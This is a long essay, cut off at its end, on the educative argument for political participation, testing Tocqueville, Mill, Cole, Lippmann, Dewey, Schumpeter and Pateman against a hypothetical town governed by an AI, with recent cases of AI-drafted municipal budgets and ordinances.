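# The Educative Argument for Political Participation and Civic Capacity under Rule by AI

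## What the educative argument claims

The educative argument for political participation is that people should govern themselves partly because doing so helps them develop. Someone who sits on a town council or speaks at a public hearing should come away knowing more about how the place runs and caring more about neighbours whose problems are different. *Learning from political participation*, a chapter in a 1992 study of British politics, traces the idea to Aristotle and its modern form to the philosophers Jean-Jacques Rousseau in the eighteenth century and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth. Artificial intelligence poses a new challenge to the argument because a machine might come to govern better than citizens do.

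In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people, a council of seven used to set the budget. Every spring the councillors fought over library hours and road repairs, and a few dozen residents came to the hearings. The budget was usually late and slightly more than the town could afford. The town then handed the job to an AI system, which reads the accounts, the road surveys and the residents' complaints and publishes a budget in an afternoon. Five years later, the roads are smoother, the reserves are full and taxes are lower. Nearly everyone, including the former councillors, agrees that the AI does the job better. The hearings have stopped because they no longer affect the budget.

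The town is invented, but real cities have gone part of the way. In June 2026 Mike Norris, the mayor of Palm Coast, Florida, sent his staff an AI-generated plan for an austerity budget, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Palm Coast Mayor Drafts AI-Generated Budget Cut Framework*. The plan called for a new stormwater fee, though Norris pointed out in his email that Palm Coast already charges one. In Kingsland, Georgia, the city manager asked ChatGPT to turn rules proposed in another county into a local ordinance on data centres, and the council passed it 3–0 less than three months later. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* reports, based on the manager's chat records, that the chatbot wrote most of the text, including the standards for water and noise. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and said they did not know who had put it together. In both cities people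 kept the final decision, which the invented town has given up.

Political theorists call such a town an algocracy or an AI epistocracy. An algocracy is a government in which algorithms make, or largely determine, public decisions. An epistocracy is rule by those most likely to make correct decisions, and in an AI epistocracy the ruler is an AI. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies "algocracy" to any system in which algorithms structure and constrain people's part in public decisions, which might include Kingsland as well. Epistocracy also has milder forms than rule by a philosopher king. Jason Brennan, in *Return of the Philosopher King?*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, lists several, such as extra votes for better-informed citizens or an expert body with a veto. The AI in the invented town is closer to Mill's good despot, an imagined absolute ruler who governs wisely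 and justly without the people's participation.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Taking part in self-government develops civic capacity in the people who take part.
2. Civic capacity is valuable.
3. Nothing else develops it as well.
4. So there is a reason for people to govern themselves.

Civic capacity here means the knowledge, judgment, public spirit, confidence and organising skill that people need to govern themselves.

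Premise 1 is a claim about cause and effect, so it could turn out to be false. Carole Pateman defends one of the strongest versions of it in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), where she holds that the main function of participation is to educate, and that "the more individuals participate the better able they become to do so". A participatory system would therefore sustain itself. If she is right, people who participate less presumably become less able to, and then participate even less.

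The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the usual explanation of why participation educates people. When a decision depends on citizens' input, they have some reason to think before they speak. They also have to justify themselves to other people, which pushes them to consider interests besides their own. For example, a resident who wants the library open on Saturdays has to persuade people who never go there. The same entry reports a doubt that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that nobody feels responsible for an outcome when no single person makes much difference to it. This is a more serious problem for a national electorate than for a seven-member council, so Premise 1 may well be true of only some kinds of participation.

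People who already care about politics also tend to be the ones who participate. Schonfeld's (1975) *The Meaning of Democratic Participation* notes that Sidney Verba, Norman Nie and Jae-on Kim, who had surveyed political activity in several countries, assumed that interest in politics leads to activity, but granted that their data did not demonstrate this and that activity could instead lead to interest. A correlation alone between participation and civic capacity therefore supports neither side.

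The argument fails without premise 3, because many things besides politics shape citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* lists families, religions and the mass media as well as schools. If lessons and debating clubs worked as well as governing, the town could keep its AI and spend some of the savings on civics teachers. The natural reply is that a mock council can teach procedure, but it leaves out the part of governing that educates citizens, which is making decisions with real effects on things like rubbish collection.

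Mill, one of the argument's own founders, poses a harder challenge to Premise 3. He wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that political institutions have no more effective way of improving a people than doing their direct work well. On that view, an AI that funds good schools and keeps bribery out of contracts might produce more capable citizens than a quarrelsome council did. Mill added that good administration is only one of the ways in which institutions improve or damage minds, so participation may still have benefits that administration cannot provide. He does not show in that passage that those benefits are large.

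The argument offers one reason for self-government, which a bad enough council could outweigh. It also applies only to the extent that people participated. In the invented town, seven councillors and a few dozen regulars did most of the learning. The other residents occasionally voted and complained about the result, and what they have lost depends on how much they learned from doing so.

### What civic capacity consists of

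The simplest part of civic capacity is knowledge, including what the council is responsible for and whether the town already has a stormwater fee. *If Democracies Need Informed Voters, How Can They Thrive While Expanding Enfranchisement?* quotes the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who hold that citizens need factual knowledge of politics even to recognize their own real interests.

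Judgment is needed when the facts don't settle what to do, as when engineers say a bridge will probably last another three years and someone has to decide whether to repair it now or borrow less and wait. Public spirit is the willingness to give weight to other people's interests, as when a couple with no children votes to pay for a new school roof. Political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics and influence it. A tenant who rings the town hall about a broken streetlight has more of it than a neighbour who says there is no point. Organising skill is the ability to get people to act together, for example by bringing thirty people to a hearing and agreeing beforehand who will speak.

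Other writers divide the subject differently, but into similar parts. Mill borrowed Jeremy Bentham's division into moral, intellectual and active qualities. Amy Gutmann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speaks of "the virtues, knowledge, and skills necessary for political participation". In Schonfeld's summary, the attitudes that Verba and Nie found in highly active Americans were involvement in politics, efficacy, information and a sense of contributing to the community. That last list omits judgment, which is probably the hardest part to measure with a questionnaire.

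A person can gain confidence without gaining knowledge, and a town whose residents become more confident but remain badly informed may be worse off than before. Evidence that participation raises people's sense of efficacy therefore supports Premise 1 only in part.

### Three reasons to value it

Premise 2 says that civic capacity is valuable without saying why, and people who accept it have quite different things in mind.

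Some think civic capacity belongs to a good human life. On this view, a person who can reason with neighbours about shared problems and take responsibility for the answer lives more fully than one who cannot, whatever the policy results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of this view regard the effects of participation on character as worthwhile in themselves. Brennan, in *Political Liberty: Who Needs It?*, describes, and appears to doubt, a related and increasingly common position among philosophers, that people's lives are stunted without equal rights to vote and stand for office. But a nurse or a football coach also exercises judgment and takes responsibility for others. To support self-government in particular, defenders need to show that *civic* capacity has a special place in a good life, or give some reason to think that people who stay out of politics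 will not develop the general virtues as well.

Civic capacity also contributes to good decisions. Mill thought that good government depends on the qualities of the people more than on anything else. He observed that rules of procedure achieve little if witnesses generally lie and judges take bribes. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows how much small differences in competence can matter. If voters sincerely choose the option they think is correct, independently of one another, and each has a better than even chance of being right, then the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows.

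Someone who cares only about good budgets might still care about educating voters, because a small change in each voter's judgement can greatly change how often the majority is right. Suppose 10,000 voters each have a 51 per cent chance of picking the better of two budgets. On average 5,100 of them pick it, with a standard deviation of about 50. The majority is wrong only if the result falls about two standard deviations or more below the average, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 per cent for the same example, which seems to be a slip.) If each voter's chance is 49 per cent instead, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. These figures are not a forecast, because real voters influence one another and share biases.

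Or one may value civic capacity as a safeguard against bad rulers. Mill argued that checks on officials can no more work by themselves than a bridle can direct a horse without a rider, and he called the public "the mainspring of the whole checking machinery". Published accounts deter theft only if somebody reads them, notices the missing money, believes that a complaint might achieve something, and finds enough other people to make the complaint effective.

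If the town's AI really does set better budgets, civic capacity can no longer be defended as a means to good decisions, at least about budgets. If the AI picks the better of two budgets 99 times in 100, teaching the voters more would improve the choice very little. Mill partly conceded this point. He thought the best system of taxation and financial administration would generally be the same under a free constitution as under an absolute monarch, but that the monarch was less likely to adopt it. The town example removes that reservation by assuming that the AI does set better budgets.

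The assumption that an AI would make better decisions is a large one. It requires a standard for "better" that does not depend on who decides, and a budget is partly a choice between what some residents want, such as a swimming pool, and what others want, such as lower taxes. The AI may also need residents to tell it what is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to show them where it is. But reporting a pothole takes very little civic capacity, and the educative argument is more interesting if we assume the AI succeeds.

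Even granting that, the good-life reason still stands. Better roads do not answer the objection that the residents have become less than they could be, though anyone who makes that objection still has to show that it is true. The safeguard reason also survives, but the safeguard is now against failures of the system. The system may work well for five years and then get worse because the supplier changes it or somebody tampers with it, and residents then have to notice and act. In Palm Coast, it took a person who knew the city's fees to see what the draft had got wrong. Keeping a human override is not enough on its own because, as Danaher points out, people may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system too complex for them to understand.

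These two remaining reasons differ in how many people need civic capacity. A few hundred residents who can read a budget and fill a meeting hall might be enough for a safeguard. But if civic capacity is part of living well, everyone who lacks it is missing part of a good life.

### Instrumental value and the right to an equal say

Something has instrumental value when it is valuable for what it brings about, and intrinsic value when it is valuable in itself. The educative argument treats political participation as instrumentally valuable because of its effect on the people who take part. The civic capacity they develop may be valuable in either way. Similarly, people practice scales to learn to play the piano, and being able to play may be worth having for its own sake.

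This separates the educative argument from the claim that people have a right to an equal say. Defenders of that right may say that an equal vote is a fair compromise among people who disagree, or that nobody should have superior power to use force on others. Some add that a community, like a person, has a right within limits to make its own mistakes. None of these arguments requires anyone to learn anything. On that last view, if the residents had not agreed to the AI, the town wronged them the day it switched it on, whereas an educative loss might take years to show.

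The educative argument can also support participation without relying on equality between citizens. Mill wanted everyone to take part, partly for the sake of their education, yet he favoured giving extra votes to the better educated. An AI that nobody in town controls would leave the residents equally powerless, so an objection based only on inequality between citizens is weaker against it than against rule by human experts, while the educative objection applies to both.

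The educative argument is instrumental, so unlike a claim that people have a right to participate, it depends on evidence about what participation does. It fails if participation teaches people nothing or makes them worse. Its focus on effects also makes it hard for supporters of epistocracy, or rule by the competent, to dismiss. Brennan holds that the choice between democracy and epistocracy depends on which would perform better in the real world. A system of government's long-term effects on its citizens are part of its performance.

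## Tocqueville and Mill on self-government as a school, 1835–1861

Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill both judged a government partly by how it shaped its citizens, and both admitted that people who govern themselves often do it badly. Tocqueville, a young Frenchman, went to the United States in 1831 on an official mission to study prisons. In *Democracy in America*, published in two parts in 1835 and 1840, he conceded that aristocracies are "infinitely more expert in the science of legislation" than democracies. He found American laws often defective, and thought the country's officials were frequently less able and less honest than an aristocracy's would have been.

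Tocqueville still saw large advantages in the American arrangement. Officials there shared the interests of the majority and held office briefly, so they could do only limited damage, which voters could repair. He also thought sharing in government was "the most powerful, and perhaps the only, means" left of interesting people in their country's welfare. A skilful, well-meaning ruler would remove much of the worry about officials' interests but would do nothing to make his subjects care about public affairs.

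### Town meetings and juries

Tocqueville wrote that town meetings "are to liberty what primary schools are to science" because they bring liberty within people's reach and teach them how to use it. He had in mind the towns of New England, which generally had two or three thousand inhabitants and no town council. In his account, the voters chose a few "selectmen" each spring to carry out their wishes. If the selectmen wanted to found a school, they called all the voters together and explained the need, the cost and the possible site. The meeting then chose the site and voted the tax. Any ten property owners with a project could also force the selectmen to call a meeting.

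The towns also had nineteen principal offices, from constable and treasurer to overseer of the poor, as well as inspectors for fences and for weights and measures. Anyone who refused an office paid a fine. Most officeholders received a fee for each task, so that poor citizens could afford to serve. If each office had one holder a year and nobody served twice, 190 people would have held office within ten years, in a town with perhaps 600 adult men. Far more people would learn from holding office this way than under a seven-member council in a town of 20,000.

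Tocqueville thought this worked because the towns had real power. He argued that people become attached to a body worth the trouble of directing, and that a town without strength and independence would contain only "people who are administered, not citizens". The small scale also helped, because someone who wanted to be noticed could run the roads well and neighbours would see the result.

Tocqueville's own account of New England complicates the claim that self-government educates citizens. He wrote that its people's political education had taken place long before, or rather that they had "arrived already educated", so the town meetings may have been more a product of civic capacity than a cause of it. He also thought that town liberty nearly always develops by itself over a long time, and that highly civilised societies have more trouble establishing it because they lose patience with its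 mistakes before the experiment is finished.

Tocqueville also saw the jury as a school, calling it a "gratuitous public school ever open". He cared most about juries in civil cases, such as disputes over property, because few people expect to face a criminal charge but anyone might be sued. He thought jurors learned the law from the judge and the lawyers, mixed with educated people and got used to judging a neighbour as they would want a neighbour to judge them. Attending to other people's affairs also made them less selfish. He did not know whether juries were any use to the people whose cases they heard, but he was "certain it is highly beneficial to those who decide the litigation". A farmer who lost his land to a bad verdict might have objected that the jurors' education did not justify his loss.

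The civil jury, as Tocqueville described it, was a closely supervised school. He called the judge's influence over its verdict almost unlimited, and said that on anything beyond plain questions of fact the jury only appeared to be a judicial body. If he was right that jurors were closely supervised and still learned from serving, people can learn a good deal under an expert's guidance, provided that they still have to give the verdict. Modern jury studies have tested part of this claim by following what jurors do after their service.

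### The mild guardian

Tocqueville at first feared that democratic nations would face something like the tyranny of the Roman emperors, which was violent but left most people's daily lives alone. By 1840 he expected a wider, gentler oppression that would "degrade men without tormenting them". He thought "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it, but he could not find a better word.

He instead described a crowd of people, all more or less equal, who live for their families and their small pleasures and hardly notice their fellow citizens. Above them stands "an immense and tutelary power", like that of a guardian over a ward. It provides for their security, manages their main concerns, directs their industry and regulates their inheritances. A parent does many of the same things to prepare a child for adult life, but this power tries to keep people in "perpetual childhood". It doesn't have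 to beat or jail anyone. Each day people have a little less occasion to decide anything, and they lose the ability through disuse.

Tocqueville did not think elections solved the problem. Citizens might take comfort in having chosen their own guardians, and he granted that this was much better than having an unaccountable ruler. But national elections come every few years, while the small matters that the administration has taken over come up every day, and he thought the daily experience did more to form people. He was even inclined to say that freedom matters less in great things than in little ones, if a people could be sure of having one without the other. Citizens who no longer ran anything would gradually lose "the faculties of thinking, feeling, and acting for themselves". Eventually they would be unable to vote sensibly either, because people who have given up the habit of governing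 themselves have little idea how to choose someone to govern them.

This last step matters most for anyone who hopes to combine expert administration with democratic control. If Tocqueville is right, the control weakens because the administration does so much. He expected such a constitution to be short-lived and to end in either freer institutions or submission to a single master. To prevent this, he proposed giving part of the administration to local bodies of private citizens, electing more officers, and protecting associations, newspapers and the courts.

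Tocqueville was making a forecast, and he said himself that his readers would find no earlier example of what he feared. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in his account, because his citizens have already withdrawn into private life by the time the guardian appears. He blamed social equality for isolating them and preparing them to accept such a government. Their passivity may therefore be one cause of it as well as one result.

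### Mill's good despot

Mill reviewed both parts of Tocqueville's book, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* he cited all of it as evidence that democracy educates citizens. Tocqueville's guardian is a nuisance as well as a danger, because it imposes petty rules. In chapter III of the *Considerations*, Mill took up a case that is harder to argue against, a despot who makes no mistakes.

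Mill begins with a saying he considered common and pernicious, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He grants for argument's sake that the despot's laws are good and his judges honest, that taxes are as light and fair as possible, and that the best people hold every post. He notes that this assumes a great deal, because such a ruler would have to be "all-seeing", with correct and detailed knowledge of every branch of government in every district, and would have only the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer (a limit that an AI system might escape). Mill grants this too, and then asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

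Mill's immediate answer is that they would be mentally passive, and that their passivity is "implied in the very idea of absolute power". People without a voice in public decisions are by definition passive about those decisions, but it does not follow that their minds are passive. Mill needs to explain how the first kind of passivity leads to the second, and the chapter contains at least three explanations, which he tends not to distinguish.

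Mill holds that thinking hard is work, and that all but a few people in a generation will do it only if they expect to put the result to use. Under a despot, subjects could at most make suggestions, which nobody in power would have to read, so most people would not bother. They would still be competent in their own trades, and there might be good scientists and a trained bureaucracy. But the public's knowledge of politics would resemble the knowledge of mechanical arts among people who "have never handled a tool".

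Mill surely overstates this. Many people know a great deal about football leagues whose results they cannot affect. He could say that this is the dilettante knowledge he meant, and that a fan who had to pick the team on Saturday would think about it differently. Hobbes's objection that a single vote makes hardly any difference in a large electorate is more serious. Mill answers in a later chapter that a vote changes how other people treat the voter. Candidates and campaigners address their arguments to those who have votes, and Mill compares everyone else to the audience in a courtroom, who may listen but know that their conclusions will not affect the verdict. To gauge the effect roughly, he invites readers to compare how much an average middle-class woman knew and cared about politics with how much her husband or brothers did. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections in 1861, though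 Mill thought they should be allowed to.

Mill's account of public office is different, because it depends on what the work requires people to do. Most people's jobs, he thought, are routine and serve only their own daily wants. A shopkeeper on a jury or in a parish office has "to weigh interests not his own", to decide between conflicting claims by some rule other than his private preferences, and to do so beside people who are more used to such questions. Mill believed that even occasional service made lower-middle-class Englishmen "very different beings" from those who had done nothing but "drive a quill, or sell goods over a counter", though he thought it taught them much less than the assembly and popular courts had taught Athenians. Without any such school, he wrote, people see a neighbour only as a rival.

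A despot could copy some of this, for example by keeping the juries. The mechanism supports giving ordinary people responsible public work, which they could do even if someone else held supreme power.

Mill also thought that affection depends on action. Someone with "nothing to do for his country", he wrote, will not care about it. This claim is about attachment, and it could hold even for people who remained well informed. He compared this attachment to family love, which depends on what relatives choose to do for one another. When the government does everything, he thought, people come to put up with the results as they would with the weather.

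Tocqueville's book contains a counterexample to Mill's claim. Tocqueville reports that under the old monarchy the French took pride in belonging to the most powerful king in the world, although they had no share in his power. He thought this instinctive patriotism could inspire great efforts in a crisis but did little to sustain steady work in peacetime, and that a people who had lost it could not get it back. So people can evidently love a country without having any part in governing it. Mill's claim is more plausible if it is about the routine concern that leads someone to read the public accounts.

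### The despot who educates

A despot might respond to all this by building schools. Mill agrees that really educating the people would be "the best apology for his despotism", but thinks it would also end the despotism, because any education that aims to make people more than machines leads them, in the long run, to claim control of their own actions. His example is the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who were taught by Jesuits. He remarks that even this schooling was real enough to give them an appetite for freedom.

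If the despot educates his subjects, therefore, they will come to want an end to his rule, but if he leaves them uneducated, he neglects what Mill regards as the main element of good government, the improvement of the people themselves. Mill makes a parallel argument about free discussion. If the despot permits a free press, local self-government and elected councils, public opinion will form, and sooner or later the majority will oppose him. If he then gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either suppress the opposition or live in a permanent quarrel that Mill thinks he is bound to lose.

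The argument is clever, but the Jesuits' pupils are a problem for the rest of the chapter. They thought hard about politics under an absolute monarchy that gave them no share in governing, though Mill argues that people in that position seldom make the effort. He can count them among the exceptional few, but he must still concede that schooling awakened them, not participation. This weakens the premise that nothing else develops civic capacity as well as self-government. His best reply is probably that the Jesuits gave their pupils ideas and a taste for freedom, but no practice in running anything.

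Mill ends the discussion by arguing that, in a country at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it relaxes people's energies more. A bad despot, once he has his pleasures, may leave people alone, but a good one "insists on doing them good" by making them manage their own business in a better way than they know. Mill blames Colbert, Louis XIV's able minister, for regulations that tied the leading French manufactures to fixed processes. He also writes that "the despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius." Augustus, the first emperor, gave Rome some forty years of mostly orderly rule. Mill thought that if those years had not first softened the Romans, they would probably have had enough spirit left to rebel against his harsher successor.

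Here the safeguard reason for valuing civic capacity becomes the claim that a good ruler weakens the people's ability to deal with the next one. The Roman case supports this only weakly, because civil wars and political killings had removed many of the likeliest rebels before Augustus was secure, and Tiberius inherited the army's loyalty. Mill also believed that harsh despotism keeps a people of slaves incapable, which makes it doubtful that mild rule weakens people more. But his argument against the good despot requires only that people who have lived under a kind despot resist a cruel one less well than people who have governed themselves.

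### Which of these claims could be tested

Some of Mill's claims cannot be tested. He holds that the active, self-helping character is intrinsically the best, and a survey will not persuade someone who prefers contentment. But most of the chapter's argument depends on claims about cause and effect, which can be tested.

| Claim | What to expect if it is true | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People think hard about public matters only when it can affect the result | People with a real say learn more than similar people without one | Those already interested seek out a say |
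| Public office teaches people to weigh others' interests | People whom a lottery puts into office or on a jury change more than those it passes over | Public spirit is hard to measure |
| People with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it | Interest falls where a town loses its council | Such towns are often in trouble already |
| A despot who educates creates a demand for self-rule | Demands for power grow as schooling spreads under an autocrat | Mill sets no deadline |
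| Mild despotism weakens resistance to the next ruler | People resist a bad ruler less after a mild despot than after self-government | There are few cases, and they differ in many ways |

Mill had none of the data this calls for. He inferred the intelligence of ordinary Athenians from the quality of the speeches that orators thought worth addressing to them. To show the benefits of freedom in general, he compared free states with despotisms of the same period, such as the Greek cities with the Persian provinces and the Italian republics with the feudal monarchies. Choosing states of the same period was sensible because it removes differences between ages. But rich trading cities may have been free partly because their merchants were strong enough to insist on it, and Mill admits that only part of the population enjoyed the freedom in all these places.

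Researchers can now better test the claims in the middle rows of the table, because courts pick jurors partly by chance and governments sometimes suspend elected councils. The claim about Augustus remains the hardest to test, and it has the most alarming implications.

### Extra votes for the educated

Mill argued that if voting educates people, those with the least education would seem to need it most, and he objected to excluding people who had little else to stimulate their minds. But his scheme would still have required voters to copy a sentence from an English book and do a simple sum in proportion in front of the registrar. They would also have had to pay some tax. Anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years would have lost the vote, as would undischarged bankrupts.

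Among those who qualified to vote, Mill proposed giving two or more votes to people whose work suggested superior intelligence, such as employers, bankers and foremen, once they had done that work successfully for perhaps three years. Members of the professions and university graduates could have extra votes too. He rejected wealth as a test except as a temporary measure. He also insisted that the extra votes must never let the educated outvote everybody else, and that the poorest person must be able to earn them by passing an examination.

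The educative argument does not depend on equal votes. Mill used it to defend plural voting, which gives educated people more votes. He thought equal voting teaches people that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge, and that a constitution should not teach this falsehood. He partly accepted the objection that equal votes force educated people to explain themselves to the uneducated, which is good for both. But he thought equal votes have the opposite effect once one group holds all the power and no longer has to listen. He argued that people learn most when they have enough power to win, but only with a good argument.

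That is a good argument against letting any single class dominate, but a weaker one for ranking voters by intelligence. Mill's own claim in chapter III counts directly against such a ranking. He says that freedom has its full invigorating effect on people's character only when each person is, or expects to become, "a citizen as fully privileged as any other". A bricklayer with one vote is not as fully privileged as his foreman with two. Mill presumably meant the open examination to give the bricklayer hope of gaining the same privileges, but a man who worked ten hours a day might have thought he had little chance of passing it.

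Mill's view of the voter's role may also limit how much national politics could teach. Lederman (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations*, shows that from the 1830s Mill distinguished representatives, who use their own judgment, from delegates, who carry out their voters' wishes. Mill called replacing representatives with delegates the one danger of democracy. He thought the people's proper task was to choose wise rulers and be able to dismiss them. Lederman concludes that Mill saw representative government itself as a way of limiting what the working classes could do, with plural voting as a further safeguard. If so, national politics could teach voters only a little, and most of their education would have to come from discussion, juries and local office, which also provide Mill's better examples.

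Lederman goes further and argues that Mill saw much of the English working class as domestic barbarians, in terms borrowed from the empire. Some of the evidence is strong, such as an 1829 letter in which Mill described millions of his countrymen as sunk in "brutal ignorance" and called them the rear-guard of civilisation. But Lederman makes too much of a passage in which Mill wrote of something worse than a flood of "Huns and Tartars". Mill was describing the spread of an economic doctrine, that labourers have a right to the whole produce of the country, not the labourers themselves. Lederman also reports a rival reading by Inder Marwah, who thinks that Mill's test of readiness was whether people had learned to care about public affairs, and that Mill found the English poor and colonial subjects wanting in the same way. In practice, though, Mill wanted English workers to have votes but not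 Indians.

### Despotism as a teacher

Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf, from the age of seventeen until Parliament took away its powers in 1858. In 1861 he published *Considerations on Representative Government*. He argues in the third chapter that no good despot can replace self-government, but in the eighteenth he defends "a vigorous despotism" for peoples he considered not yet fit to rule themselves, including India's. He thought Britain's colonies "of European race" should have full control of their internal affairs.

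Mill used the educative argument to reconcile the two chapters. He held that the one indispensable merit of a government is that it helps its people, or at least does not hinder them, in taking the next step in their development. A people that had never obeyed any law needed to learn obedience, and an elected assembly would only reproduce its disorder. A people used to slavery needed to learn to follow general rules without an overseer, under what he called a government of leading-strings, after the straps that held up toddlers. He accepted such a government only as a means of "gradually training the people to walk alone". If it got them through one stage in a way that unfitted them for the next, it had failed, as he thought had happened in ancient Egypt and in China. Tocqueville condemned his guardian by the same standard, because its authority, unlike a parent's, was not meant to end.

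Several modern scholars regard this as a defence of empire. According to the summary in Chiu and Taylor's *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), Uday Mehta accuses Mill of putting progress ahead of consent, which let him overlook exploitation, and of letting the supposed history of a whole people decide each member's rights. Jennifer Pitts says Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse, and that he relied on only a crude contrast between barbarous and civilised societies.

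Chiu and Taylor defend the coherence of Mill's theory, though not colonialism itself. They reconstruct a sequence of reforms, each meant to build a quality that self-government needs. The despot first establishes obedience and steady work. He then replaces arbitrary commands with law and gives peasants secure land at fixed rents, so that they have reason to plan and save. He encourages resistance to local tyrants, brings regional representatives into advisory councils and eventually makes himself unnecessary. On this reading, Mill's chapters do not conflict, because the good despot he condemns in chapter III is one who stays on after his people are ready to govern themselves.

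Mill also knew how badly the teaching had gone. In Bengal the British mistook a class of hereditary rent collectors for landowners and gave them the land, hoping they would improve it as English landlords did, but Mill wrote that they became Irish landlords instead. He blamed the inability of "ordinary minds" to imagine a society unlike their own. In the *Considerations* he says that foreign rulers "do not feel with the people", and that European settlers tended to think the inhabitants "mere dirt under their feet".

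Mill never satisfactorily explains why a despot would work towards his own removal. Chiu and Taylor find a few hints. A king may empower his subjects to defeat local lords, for instance, and regret it later. For India, Mill relied on professional administrators who had no duty except to the governed and little chance to profit from misrule. These conditions give administrators fewer reasons to govern badly, but don't give them a reason to leave. Chiu and Taylor point out that Mill was much less trusting at home. In *The Subjection of Women* he treated it as a commonplace that men in general are unfit for power, even over wives they may love.

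The defence answers the charge of inconsistency, but Mill's theory has another weakness: the despot decides when the subjects are ready to govern themselves. Mill argues in Chapter III that people without a share in government become passive and lose interest in public affairs. A colonial government that produced those effects could then cite them as proof that its subjects still needed it. Mill's evidence of unreadiness was weak even by his own standards. He acknowledged that people in an "Asiatic village" might have long practice in managing common business and a fairly effective popular government at that level. Tocqueville would have called that a primary school of liberty. Mill objected that such people might have little sympathy with anyone beyond the village, and concluded that they needed a central authority to widen their view.

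India's history under British rule fits the idea that educated subjects will demand self-government better than the theory that a despot will prepare them for it and then leave. Many founders of the Indian National Congress had an English education, and they used it to ask for a larger share in governing their country. The Congress was founded in 1885, and Britain left in 1947.

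## The participatory democrats and the workplace, from the 1920s on

Mill relied mainly on juries and local office to educate people whose jobs taught them little. But jury service took up only a few days in the life of a weaver who might work for forty years. Adam Smith had warned in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of thinking and becomes "altogether incapable of judging" his country's larger interests. Smith wanted the state to help pay for schools. In the twentieth century, the writers scholars now call participatory democrats proposed to change the work itself by giving workers a share in running their workplaces.

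Mill had partly anticipated the participatory democrats, as Pateman (1970) points out in *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, an Oxford thesis that covers much the same ground as her book of that year. In his *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill expected workers eventually to own their firms together and to elect and remove the managers. He hoped this would turn every job into "a school of the social sympathies and the practical intelligence". The idea was a side issue in Mill's political theory, but G. D. H. Cole built a whole theory of democracy on it.

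### Cole's guilds

Cole, an English socialist who later taught political theory at Oxford, asked why millions of British workers had the vote but so little power. He argued that their jobs had trained them to be subservient, and that a weaver who takes orders all week does not become an independent-minded citizen on polling day. He wrote that most people, if asked to name the fundamental evil in modern society, would say poverty "when they ought to answer SLAVERY".

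Cole called his remedy guild socialism, and *Guild Socialism Restated* (1920) contains his most developed plan for it. Workers in each workshop would run it together and elect representatives to local and regional guilds, with a national congress at the top. Consumers would have their own councils. Residents of each ward would take part in a town commune, along with people from the guilds. He thought that nobody can represent another person as a whole, but that someone can represent what a group wants for one purpose, such as running a mine. The miners would know something about the job they were electing someone to do, and because they would keep meeting after the election, they could criticise or recall their representative.

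Cole wanted workers to elect the people who directed them, but he did not think choosing technical experts raised any question of democracy. By that distinction, using software to calculate the load on a pit prop raises no such question, but using it to set shifts does, because the software then directs workers who did not elect it.

The link between servility at work and servility in politics is not obvious, though Pateman remarks that Cole tended to treat it as if it were. The weaver may also stay out of politics because she is tired and poor, or because neither party offers her much. Cole himself thought that vast inequalities of wealth were fatal to democracy, so it is hard to say how much of her absence from politics he could blame on taking orders at work.

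### Whether the public can judge at all

While Cole was designing guilds, the American journalist Walter Lippmann was losing faith in the voter. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that people respond to a "pseudo-environment", a picture of the world assembled from news reports and stereotypes. A shopkeeper in Ohio might have firm views on Mexican oil, though he has never seen a Mexican oil well and has perhaps half an hour a day for the newspaper. Lippmann proposed that bureaus of experts establish the facts for officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he also rejected the hope that education would solve the problem, arguing that new issues arise faster than anyone can teach citizens about them. He limited the public's role to supporting or opposing the people in charge, based on outward signs such as whether they kept to the rules.

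The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both books and answered them at length in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of the diagnosis. But he thought that experts who lost touch with ordinary people would become a class with interests of its own, and he denied that the public's present ignorance showed a fixed limit. A mechanic in 1927 could talk about amperes as Newton could not have done, because he lived among electrical tools and people who understood them. Better communication, Dewey thought, and a revival of local community might do the same for public questions. (Lippmann and Dewey never held a formal debate. The communication theorist James Carey did most to present their books as one, in the 1980s.)

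Dewey was right that people's knowledge depends heavily on their surroundings, but he said less about whether they have time to learn. A better newspaper does not give a nurse with two children more time to read it. Cole's scheme deals with the shortage of time more directly, because a weaver learns a good deal about her mill just by going to work.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter abandoned the ideal of an educated public. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he defined democracy as a method of choosing leaders, in which politicians compete for votes and the winners make the decisions. He thought voters should then let the winners govern, and he disapproved even of bombarding representatives with letters. In his view, the typical citizen argues about politics in a way that the citizen himself would find childish in his own line of business. A lawyer, for example, masters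 his brief because he has to argue it in court, but reads political news much less carefully. Schumpeter did not expect lectures or discussion groups to help, because he blamed this carelessness on citizens' lack of responsibility for the result.

Schumpeter's argument is very close to Mill's view that people think hard only when their conclusions count, but Schumpeter held that in a large electorate their conclusions never do. So anyone who wanted to save the educative argument had to find a place where ordinary people could have real responsibility.

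### Pateman's reply

By the 1960s most academic theorists of democracy had followed Schumpeter. Pateman gives several reasons. Surveys had found that most citizens took little interest in politics, and that authoritarian attitudes were common among the poorest. Germany's Weimar Republic had high participation before it collapsed into fascism. Many theorists, including Giovanni Sartori, concluded that a good deal of apathy kept democracies stable. Sartori wrote that apathy was "nobody's fault".

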